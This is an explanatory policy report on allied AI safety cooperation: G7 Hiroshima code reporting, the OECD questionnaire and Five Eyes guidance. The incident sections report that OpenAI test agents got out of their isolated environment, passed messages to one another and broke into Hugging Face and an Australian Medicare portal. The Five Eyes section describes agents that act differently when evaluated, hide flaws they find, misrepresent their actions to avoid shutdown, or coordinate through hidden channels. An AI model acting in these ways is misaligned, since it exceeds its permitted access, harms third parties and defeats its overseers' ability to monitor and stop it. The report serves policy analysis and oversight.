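# AI safety cooperation among Canada, Europe, the Five Eyes and the G7: prospects and obstacles

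## Which countries and forums are involved, and why do they discuss AI safety together?

Canada, the countries of Europe and their allies in North America, Asia and the Pacific belong to several overlapping groups that cooperate on economic policy, intelligence, law and human rights. Since 2023 these groups have also discussed the safety of artificial intelligence, especially the most capable general-purpose systems. "AI safety" here covers both people misusing these systems, for instance to break into computers or help build weapons, and the systems acting against their operators' instructions. Nearly all the leading AI companies in the allied countries are American, but people use their products, and those products can damage computers, all over the world. This is the main reason allied governments discuss AI safety together.

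### The forums and their powers

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part but does not hold the rotating annual presidency. The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. Its leaders meet once a year and issue statements that carry political weight but have no legal force. In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies.

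The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of British and American code-breaking in the Second World War, and its members share intercepted communications under the UKUSA Agreement. Their agencies can warn one another, and sometimes the public, about threats, but they cannot make rules for companies.

The European Union (EU), which has 27 member states, can pass laws that bind companies directly. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate these models, demand information from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions.

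The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states and drafts treaties, mostly on human rights, which bind the states that ratify them. It opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

| | G7 | Five Eyes | European Union | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | member | member | – | observer |
| United Kingdom | member | member | left in 2020 | member |
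| United States | member | member | – | observer |
| France, Germany, Italy | member | – | member | member |
| Japan | member | – | – | observer |
| Australia, New Zealand | – | member | – | – |
| The other 24 EU states | through the EU only | – | member | member |
| *Main instrument* | leaders' statements | shared intelligence | law | treaties |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to both the G7 and the Five Eyes, so they are the natural link between the two. No country belongs to all four bodies. A G7 deal would leave out Australia, and a Five Eyes deal would leave out the EU, the only one of the four that can fine a company.

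### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains such models. Training requires computing power, or compute. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Regulators are interested in compute because it is expensive, physical and countable. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses special risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

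Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter. The difference matters for safety policy because a developer can withdraw or patch a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) counted both new names among the signs of a retreat from safety as a theme. Canada also has an institute. Much of the work these bodies hope to do is pre-deployment testing, which looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour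 before a model is released.

A voluntary commitment is a published promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can directly enforce, whereas breaking a binding rule carries a penalty. Most of the allies' agreements on AI so far are voluntary.

### Who has leverage

Scott (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, noted in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* that the United States and China hold most of the technology. American developers include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), Meta, xAI and Google, which runs much of its research from London. America's allies have smaller developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would buy Aleph Alpha, a German company, after the Canadian and German governments formed what they call a Sovereign Tech Alliance.

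The hardware companies are more spread out. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Taiwan belongs to none of the four forums. The Netherlands is represented at the G7 only through the EU, but its government licenses the export of ASML's machines and so controls one of the few chokepoints outside American control.

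Data centres are easier to move than a chip industry. The largest ones for AI are in the United States, but Shamir and Khullar pointed to a planned one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They also cited a 2025 upper-bound estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027. Construction on that scale will go wherever developers can get power and permission, including places with no obligations to the G7.

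The allies do have customers. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. With the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the total is roughly 700 million, about twice the population of the United States, and most of these people live in rich countries that pay for software. A government can set market-access conditions, which are rules that apply to anyone selling in its territory, wherever the seller is based.

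Shamir and Khullar argued that the G7 countries, "largely in control of the AI value chain", are well placed to act together on the security of models and chips. This is true of the seven as a group, but without the United States, the other six have smaller developers, some important suppliers and a large market. According to Scott, Washington opposes multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage.

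Until August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers were to begin, EU institutions depended on developers to grant them access to models. In 2026 they wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried them. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. Responding to Anthropic's reluctance, the Commission's spokesman said that from August the EU would make sure it got access if it needed it.

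Several allies would prefer not to depend on favours. In the first days of June 2026, as Scott described, three governments published different plans. The White House issued an executive order on national-security measures for advanced models, with no mandatory rules for developers. The Commission proposed support for European chips, cloud computing and open-source software. Canada promised closer international alliances and public money for AI infrastructure. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has become the best-known advocate of joint action by middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China.

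### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of AI summits, separate from the standing forums, brings in more countries, including China. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where nearly 30 governments, among them the United States, China and Canada, signed a communiqué. Hemmadi (2023), in *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*, reported that the signatories agreed that people should make and use AI safely, promised risk-based policies with transparency and testing, and left the details of a planned scientific network for later. Some scholars and rival developers objected even then that talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms or served the big companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts spoke instead of "action" and investment,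 and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. India hosted the next summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the four summits produced a binding obligation for any developer.

### Why 2026 was different

Two incidents in mid-2026 made a long-standing worry a practical problem. Both involved OpenAI's AI agents during internal tests. AI agents are models that work through many steps on their own using software tools.

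The larger one hit Hugging Face, an American company with French founders that hosts models and datasets for developers around the world. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. Agents that got stuck found weaknesses in a piece of shared infrastructure, used it to leave one another messages, reached the internet through it, and searched elsewhere for the answers. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days reconstructing the episode. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace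 investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been in contact and roughly 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 20 July its staff determined that their agents were responsible. A team at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites several such missed signals from the company's technical report.

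OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is poor evidence of how its public products behave. The agents' aim was also narrow, to pass an exam, and according to OpenAI the break-in did not improve their scores. Loss of control usually means that a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day of the alert, but for about a week before that, nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and their operators may have fewer security staff or be less willing to disclose an incident.

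Both companies are American, but the case quickly became a matter for foreign governments too. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for mandatory testing, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, The National (2026) reported. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By mid-September, the heads of both developers were saying the industry should slow down. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning, while President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

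The Australian incident was much smaller, but it is more instructive about cooperation. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, got past the portal's restrictions and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

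OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the event, when it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the last month of delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The Australian side was also slow. Staff first opened the email the following afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute heard of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded that investigators would also have to ask why government systems had missed the intrusion in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

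Europe at first seemed to fare better. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the July incidents before the public knew, according to The Financial Express, a newspaper in Bangladesh. The AI Act may have helped. But another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Outside researchers found the takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

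In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome being required to report incidents caused by their agents. They also conceded that such reporting was voluntary for now, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make these reports compulsory and set up a regulator able to impose heavy penalties. His government wants to bring the law to parliament in 2027.

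## What has the G7 agreed on AI, and has it changed what companies do?

The G7's list of good practice for AI developers has included reporting incidents to public authorities since 2023, and Australia now wants to make such reporting compulsory. The list is voluntary, but it is the most detailed agreement on AI safety that the seven governments have reached, and public records show which companies have adopted it.

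### The Hiroshima process and its code of conduct

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October, according to the National Law Review, they announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The principles are short instructions, such as to identify and reduce risks before and after a system goes on the market. The code largely repeats them as "actions", with a few paragraphs of explanation for each. G7 ministers adopted a fuller package in December. According to *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of gender in international AI governance, that package contains twelve principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

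The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains these actions, here in shortened form:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish reports on what each system can do, where it fails and how testers evaluated it.
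4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models, servers and data against theft, including theft by insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
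10. Help to develop technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action lists dangers that developers should test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should test in secure environments and at several stages, especially before release. The OpenAI test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face was an attempt at this kind of testing, but the environment turned out not to be secure.

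The code sets no standard for how much developers should do. They should not build or release systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code does not define "substantial". It also sets no deadline for reporting an incident. Under action 4, developers should share information about incidents with public authorities "as appropriate", so one could argue either way about whether OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach fell short of the code.

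The G7 seems to have intended the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Each country could implement the code in its own way. The G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether companies followed it.

### What companies have to report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies, took on the monitoring. It drew up a questionnaire, piloted it in the summer of 2024 and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Companies fill it in and the OECD publishes their answers. The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire had 39 questions in seven parts, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main independent study of the scheme. Most questions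 were open-ended, and companies could write as much or as little as they liked. By then 57 countries had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process, so its political reach is much wider than the G7's membership.

Version 2.0 of the form followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) stressed that it was now easier for small and medium-sized enterprises to use. It has more checkboxes, and it separates companies that train models from those that build applications on them or only use them.

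Some additions matter more for frontier developers. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies explain how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". They also report whether national AI safety institutes take part in their red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A question on the security of test environments has boxes for network isolation and limits on outgoing internet access. Companies that make AI agents can tick boxes for limits on the agents' tools, human ability to interrupt the agents, activity logs and monitoring of how several agents interact, and there is also a box for "Not currently implemented".

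The Hugging Face incident soon showed that these were the right questions. But OpenAI had meant to run that test in isolation, so it could have ticked the box for network isolation in good faith. A questionnaire of this type records the safeguards a company believes it has, but finding out whether they work requires testing them.

### Who has reported, and who checks

The OECD's public list showed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 as of its latest entry on 19 November 2026. The record for the companies that matter most to frontier safety is as follows.

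| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | – | yes |
| Google | yes | – | probably |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | – |
| Cohere | – | yes | yes |
| Mistral | – | yes | – |
| Meta | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – |

("Probably" because one American entry for 2026 has no name. Google's entry for 2025 is blank in the same way.)

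The pledges come from a list of 55 organisations that the OECD (2026) published with version 2.0. About 20 of these organisations had a new report online by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral missed the 1 September cut-off for the OECD's next analysis, but they may still file because there is no final deadline. Meta and xAI have never reported, and no Chinese company is on the list.

Many of the participants have little to do with frontier models. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD wanted breadth, and a transport company may well learn from taking part. So a rising number of participants is a poor measure of how much the public knows about the most dangerous systems.

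According to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD may remove a company from its list if the company's answers prove inaccurate or its conduct does not match them, but someone outside the OECD, such as a journalist or a whistleblower, would have to find the discrepancy first.

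The pilot rules also required a new report every twelve months, with removal as the penalty for not submitting one. When the OECD announced the final version, it only "invited" annual updates.

### What the reports contain

The OECD's own summary of the first 20 submissions, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, is fairly upbeat. Developers of highly capable models described thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and companies generally reported secure test environments and gradual releases. Watermarking was still rare outside the larger firms. Several participants also said that answering the questions had the unexpected benefit of getting their technical, legal and executive staff to talk to one another and settle who was responsible for what.

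Bogen and her co-authors, who work or worked at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read 24 submissions, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, surveyed people in the field (110 responses) and interviewed designers and users of the scheme. They found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies seldom separated current practices from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show readers whether the programmes worked.

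The form was partly at fault, because many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", to which the natural answer is yes. But the study also noted that the companies under the most public scrutiny, with the most staff to write a detailed reply, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and referred readers to documents they had already published. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists the length of each submission. Microsoft's ran to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30, Google's to 28 and Anthropic's to 10. A short report with good links can be more useful than a long one, but it is harder to compare with others, and the company can change the linked pages later.

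Version 2.0 of the questionnaire deals with some of this, since tick-box answers are easy to compare. But it doesn't require companies to link their mitigations to particular risks, and a company can complete it without naming any risk it faces. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found a similar gap in what the world's 100 largest companies publish about AI risks. Of those companies, 71 reported some kind of mitigation but rarely tied it to a particular risk.

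### Have companies changed their behaviour?

The studies of the submissions cover what companies wrote, not what they would have done without the code. Participants described better internal coordination to the OECD, which is a real but small effect. Beyond that, the G7's influence is hard to separate from that of binding law. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), an MLex comment on the OECD's analysis, lists among the trends that companies cite EU legislation as informing how they govern AI. If companies did tighten their procedures, fear of EU fines may explain it better than a voluntary code.

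AI developers overall became less open about their foundation models (large, general-purpose models) in 2025, the first year of the reporting framework, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They had become more open the year before.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Three of the four had filed Hiroshima reports. The code did not oblige them to keep those promises, and a company can answer the form's question about thresholds just as fully after loosening them.

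The institute's grades are weak evidence that the code changes what companies do. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, while xAI and Mistral, which had not reported, failed. But Meta came fourth without ever having reported. More likely, companies with safety teams and written policies find the questionnaire easy to fill in, so reporting is more a sign of existing effort than a cause of it.

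### Kananaskis: adoption and growth

By the time companies filed their first reports, the G7's leaders had shifted their focus to AI adoption. Canada hosted the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, where the main AI text was a statement on "AI for Prosperity". In it, the leaders spoke of driving "innovation and adoption of secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" (G7, 2025). The two main initiatives were a "GovAI Grand Challenge", meant to get governments using AI faster, and a roadmap to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt it. Shamir and Khullar complained that the safety of leading models was mostly absent from the discussions.

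The Canadian Press' *G7 members agree to increase use of artificial intelligence in public sector* (2025) reported that Canada promised "rapid solution labs" on obstacles to AI in public services, and that G7 members agreed to compile a catalogue of open-source tools they could share. Later that year, G7 technology ministers said that the labs had taken place and that work on the catalogue was continuing (G7, 2025).

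*Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), is the members' own account of how they carried out the roadmap, and it is mostly a list of budgets. Canada lists C$174 million over three years for programmes that help businesses adopt AI and bring research to market. The EU lists its InvestAI plan, worth €200 billion in public and private money, and the United States lists its AI Action Plan and a set of executive orders, some of them on building data centres faster. Many of these programmes would have existed without the G7. For example, the first programme in the UK's entry dates from January 2025, five months before the summit. The Hiroshima process appears near the end, where Canada says it "supported the continued uptake" of the reporting framework.

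### Évian: frontier models return to the agenda

The mood had changed a year later, when France hosted the summit at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026, largely because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The leaders addressed frontier models in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which was otherwise about energy, trade and global imbalances.

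The paragraph lists three tasks. Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in finance, with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. A standing group of G7 cyber experts should, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant bodies in existing G7 groups.

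Press accounts made this sound firmer. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026, based on Reuters) reported that the leaders were tasking officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but the official text uses the verb "discuss". The official paragraph sets no deadline and mentions neither pre-deployment testing nor any duty for developers.

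Finance is nevertheless a sensible place to start. Banks depend on a lot of shared and often old software, and their supervisors can already make them fix it. Supervisors can also limit how a bank uses an AI model, but they have little say over how Anthropic or OpenAI trains one, so the task is more about protecting the targets of an attack than making the models safer.

The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* points out. The OECD had launched version 2.0 in Paris less than three weeks earlier, at an event held alongside a G7 ministerial meeting. One of the summit's nine declarations covered children's safety online, including age-appropriate AI systems. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common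 standards" for assessing AI models. That is the closest the leaders came to joint testing, and its effect also depends on how officials carry it out.

On the last day, the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several AI start-ups. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) notes that G7 leaders had held a formal session with business figures at a summit only once before, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Kirton hoped the executives would persuade President Trump that the G7 needed a common approach, if only so that their companies would not face eight different sets of rules.

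Access to advanced American models was the more pressing subject. Days before the summit, the American government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the other leaders wanted a way around the ban. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, chiefly to strengthen their cyber defences. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress within weeks. In mid-July Bitter still described the scheme as only a reported initiative and linked it to the idea of a US-led coalition on AI.

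Such a scheme could make the allies safer, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever has to fix them. It would not make the models themselves any safer, and it would leave Washington to decide who counts as trusted. That could improve safety if the United States required good security from anyone who wants access, but it could also weaken safety, because a government that depends on American permission may be reluctant to fine an American developer.

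### Keeping promises and making models safer

G7 members appear to follow through on their AI commitments more than the group's reputation for grand statements without follow-up would suggest. Kirton, writing for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, put members' compliance with these commitments at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments made at Kananaskis, which included those on AI, the average was 91% and the American score was 84%.

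The group usually selects specific commitments from the summit texts and tracks what each member does about them until the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. Analysts then average the scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100%. A government that partially complied with every commitment would average 0 and score 50%. A score of 74% corresponds to an average of +0.48, roughly midway between partial and full compliance.

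These scores measure whether each government kept its commitments, so they depend heavily on what it committed to. A government that promises to help small businesses adopt AI can comply by running a grant programme for them. Finance ministers who undertake to discuss the risks of frontier models comply by holding the discussion. All seven members could score 100% on promises like these in a year when every developer cut its testing in half. Keeping some of these promises might even add to the danger, since a government that puts AI agents into its public services faster has more to lose when an agent misbehaves.

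Governments can also get high scores most easily by promising to do what they had already planned. Kirton is right that the United States largely keeps its G7 commitments on AI, including under President Trump. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a stronger commitment from the United States, but it may equally show that the country agrees only to commitments that require little of it. Compliance scores provide no evidence about safety because the G7 has made no commitment with a measurable result for models, such as that no developer releases a frontier model before a safety institute has tested it.

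### Should the reports be compulsory?

da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, proposed a way to give the Hiroshima process more force without a treaty. G7 members would each require organisations that develop or deploy AI in their territory to submit the reports. They could do this by law, or they could make a report a condition of public contracts and funding. A country that preferred to run its own system could do so, provided that its questions matched the OECD's. A council drawn from several sectors would then review the answers, publish the best practices it found and suggest improvements to the code. This last part answers their main complaint, that a company can enter false information or describe poor practices and still appear under the scheme's brand.

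Participants have reasons to prefer the present arrangement. They told the OECD that they strongly objected to any ranking of reports, because it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participating organisations, heard similar objections when they suggested a scoring system. The worry is reasonable, because a company that expects a regulator to read its answers will have its lawyers write them. Compulsory reporting would also cost small firms proportionally more. Da Mota and colleagues themselves stressed that no other transparency scheme had comparable support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers. That support might not last if reporting became compulsory.

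The argument that voluntary reporting encourages honesty is weakened by how guarded the reports are. The largest developers give cautious, general answers even though nobody grades them, and the companies most in need of scrutiny can choose not to report. A legal duty would at least bring in Meta and xAI. A government could limit that duty to companies that train frontier models, which can easily afford the paperwork, and keep reporting voluntary for everyone else, including the Korean school.

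A law requiring companies to complete the current form would get more of them to take part, but their reports would mostly be like the current ones. Fairly modest changes would make the reports worth reading. *Unmitigated?* recommends that companies state which risk each safeguard addresses, and Bogen and colleagues want them to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and with what result. The OECD could ask for both in the next version of the questionnaire without any new law.

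Governments could also use procurement to encourage reporting. Bogen et al. suggest that a good report should count in a company's favour when it bids for contracts, and da Mota et al. would go further and require one. Either policy would give a developer that sells to several G7 governments a commercial reason to report, and a ministry can write the requirement into its next contract.

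## What do the Five Eyes do about AI?

Most of the Five Eyes' public work on AI is security advice, which the five countries' cyber agencies write together, mainly for organisations that use AI or might face attacks from hackers who use it. The Five Eyes have no counterpart to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Their security ministers meet once a year and publish a communiqué. The countries also share classified reporting through channels that long predate AI, and the public sees almost none of it.

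Six agencies produce most of the advice: the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two American bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All except CISA are part of, or are themselves, signals-intelligence services, which mainly intercept foreign communications. These services know a lot about hacking, partly from running their own hacking operations.

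### Advice for organisations that run AI

The NSA led an early joint guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. NSA (2024) wrote the guide for the owners of American national-security systems and for defence contractors running AI someone else built, but thought others could use it too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice covers preparing a secure environment, protecting the system continuously, and operating and maintaining it securely. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) has the traditional aims of computer security, which are to keep attackers from stealing data, tampering with a system or putting it out of action.

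NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024) leaves out most people who use frontier models. It is for organisations that run AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, not for customers of a service that an outside provider runs, such as companies that use ChatGPT or Claude on the developer's servers. The guide therefore matters mainly for open-weight models and for systems that a vendor has handed over, and it contains little for developers of closed frontier models to act on.

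### The guide on AI agents

The next major guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), did address developers. It has separate advice for the developers, vendors and operators of AI agents. All six agencies co-wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

Its main recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Less than a year earlier, at Kananaskis, three of the five governments had agreed to speed up the use of AI in public services. A ministry can follow both policies if it starts with routine tasks, but not if it moves quickly on important ones.

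The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent can reach email, contracts and financial systems, so an attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to it can change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration.** A system checks an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and goes on relying on the answer after circumstances have changed.
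- **Behaviour.** An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. If its goal is to keep a server running as long as possible, it might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structure.** Agents that depend on one another pass on errors, or an attacker's instructions, until the whole system fails.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a decision, and afterwards nobody can work out from the logs which one caused the mistake.

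Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, build in points where a person can interrupt it, and test whether it exploits loopholes in its instructions. They should vary the tests, for instance by running agents with and without other agents present. Vendors and operators should widen an agent's access in stages, keep agents from altering their own logs, and require human approval for actions that are hard to undo. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

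The part on behaviour is the closest the alliance has come in public to discussing loss of control. The agencies warn that agents may act differently under evaluation, conceal vulnerabilities they have found, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. They also describe how one compromised agent could spread malicious plans to others through hidden channels. The Hugging Face break-in ten weeks later involved this sort of coordination between agents, but the agencies had expected an attacker to start it, and at OpenAI there was no attacker. Their advice still fits the case well, particularly the advice to check regularly whether agents can get around barriers to communication.

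The agencies' guidance is voluntary. They describe it as general and accept no liability for it. The guide on agents has no reporting scheme, unlike the Hiroshima code, which comes with a public questionnaire.

### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the six agencies published a much shorter statement. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both cyber attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The statement made news around the world. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) described it as a warning that AI was about to "supercharge" hacking.

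The agencies urged boards and executives to treat the risk as a business matter and not leave it to the IT department. They advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that no longer receives them, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They conceded that none of this was new, but argued that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so organisations that used to get away with slow updates no longer will.

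The statement says vendors should make their products secure by design and by default. It makes no specific request to the developers of frontier models, although those models prompted it. It also doesn't name a model or cite any figures, so outsiders had to take its forecast largely on trust. The Hugging Face break-in soon made the forecast look reasonable.

Warnings do little for organisations that are slow to act on them. Australia's home affairs department told 104 government agencies on 27 May that frontier AI was cutting the time available to fix vulnerabilities, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The Medicare breach happened about three weeks later, and the government still had not noticed it when the six agency heads published their statement.

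### What the security ministers agreed

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five countries gave AI less attention in 2025 than in 2024. AI was the first topic in the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2024), where the ministers worried mostly about disinformation, malware, terrorist content and sexual abuse images. The Five Country Ministerial (2025), in London, concentrated on migration, drugs, child abuse and foreign interference, and its communiqué has no section on AI.

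In 2026 AI was again one of five priorities. The ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, and their host, Tony Burke, said the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Daily Sabah's *'Five Eyes' intel alliance weighs using AI to combat terrorism*. He then listed counterterrorism, drug smuggling, scams and organised crime, which are the usual business of interior ministers.

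The most important passage for AI safety in the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026) is half a sentence, which reports that the ministers discussed the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They published no criteria for identifying such a model, such as a compute threshold, a list of dangerous capabilities or a test. The communiqué also does not specify who would scrutinise a model that met the description or what would happen to it. The summary in the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) adds only the list of priorities.

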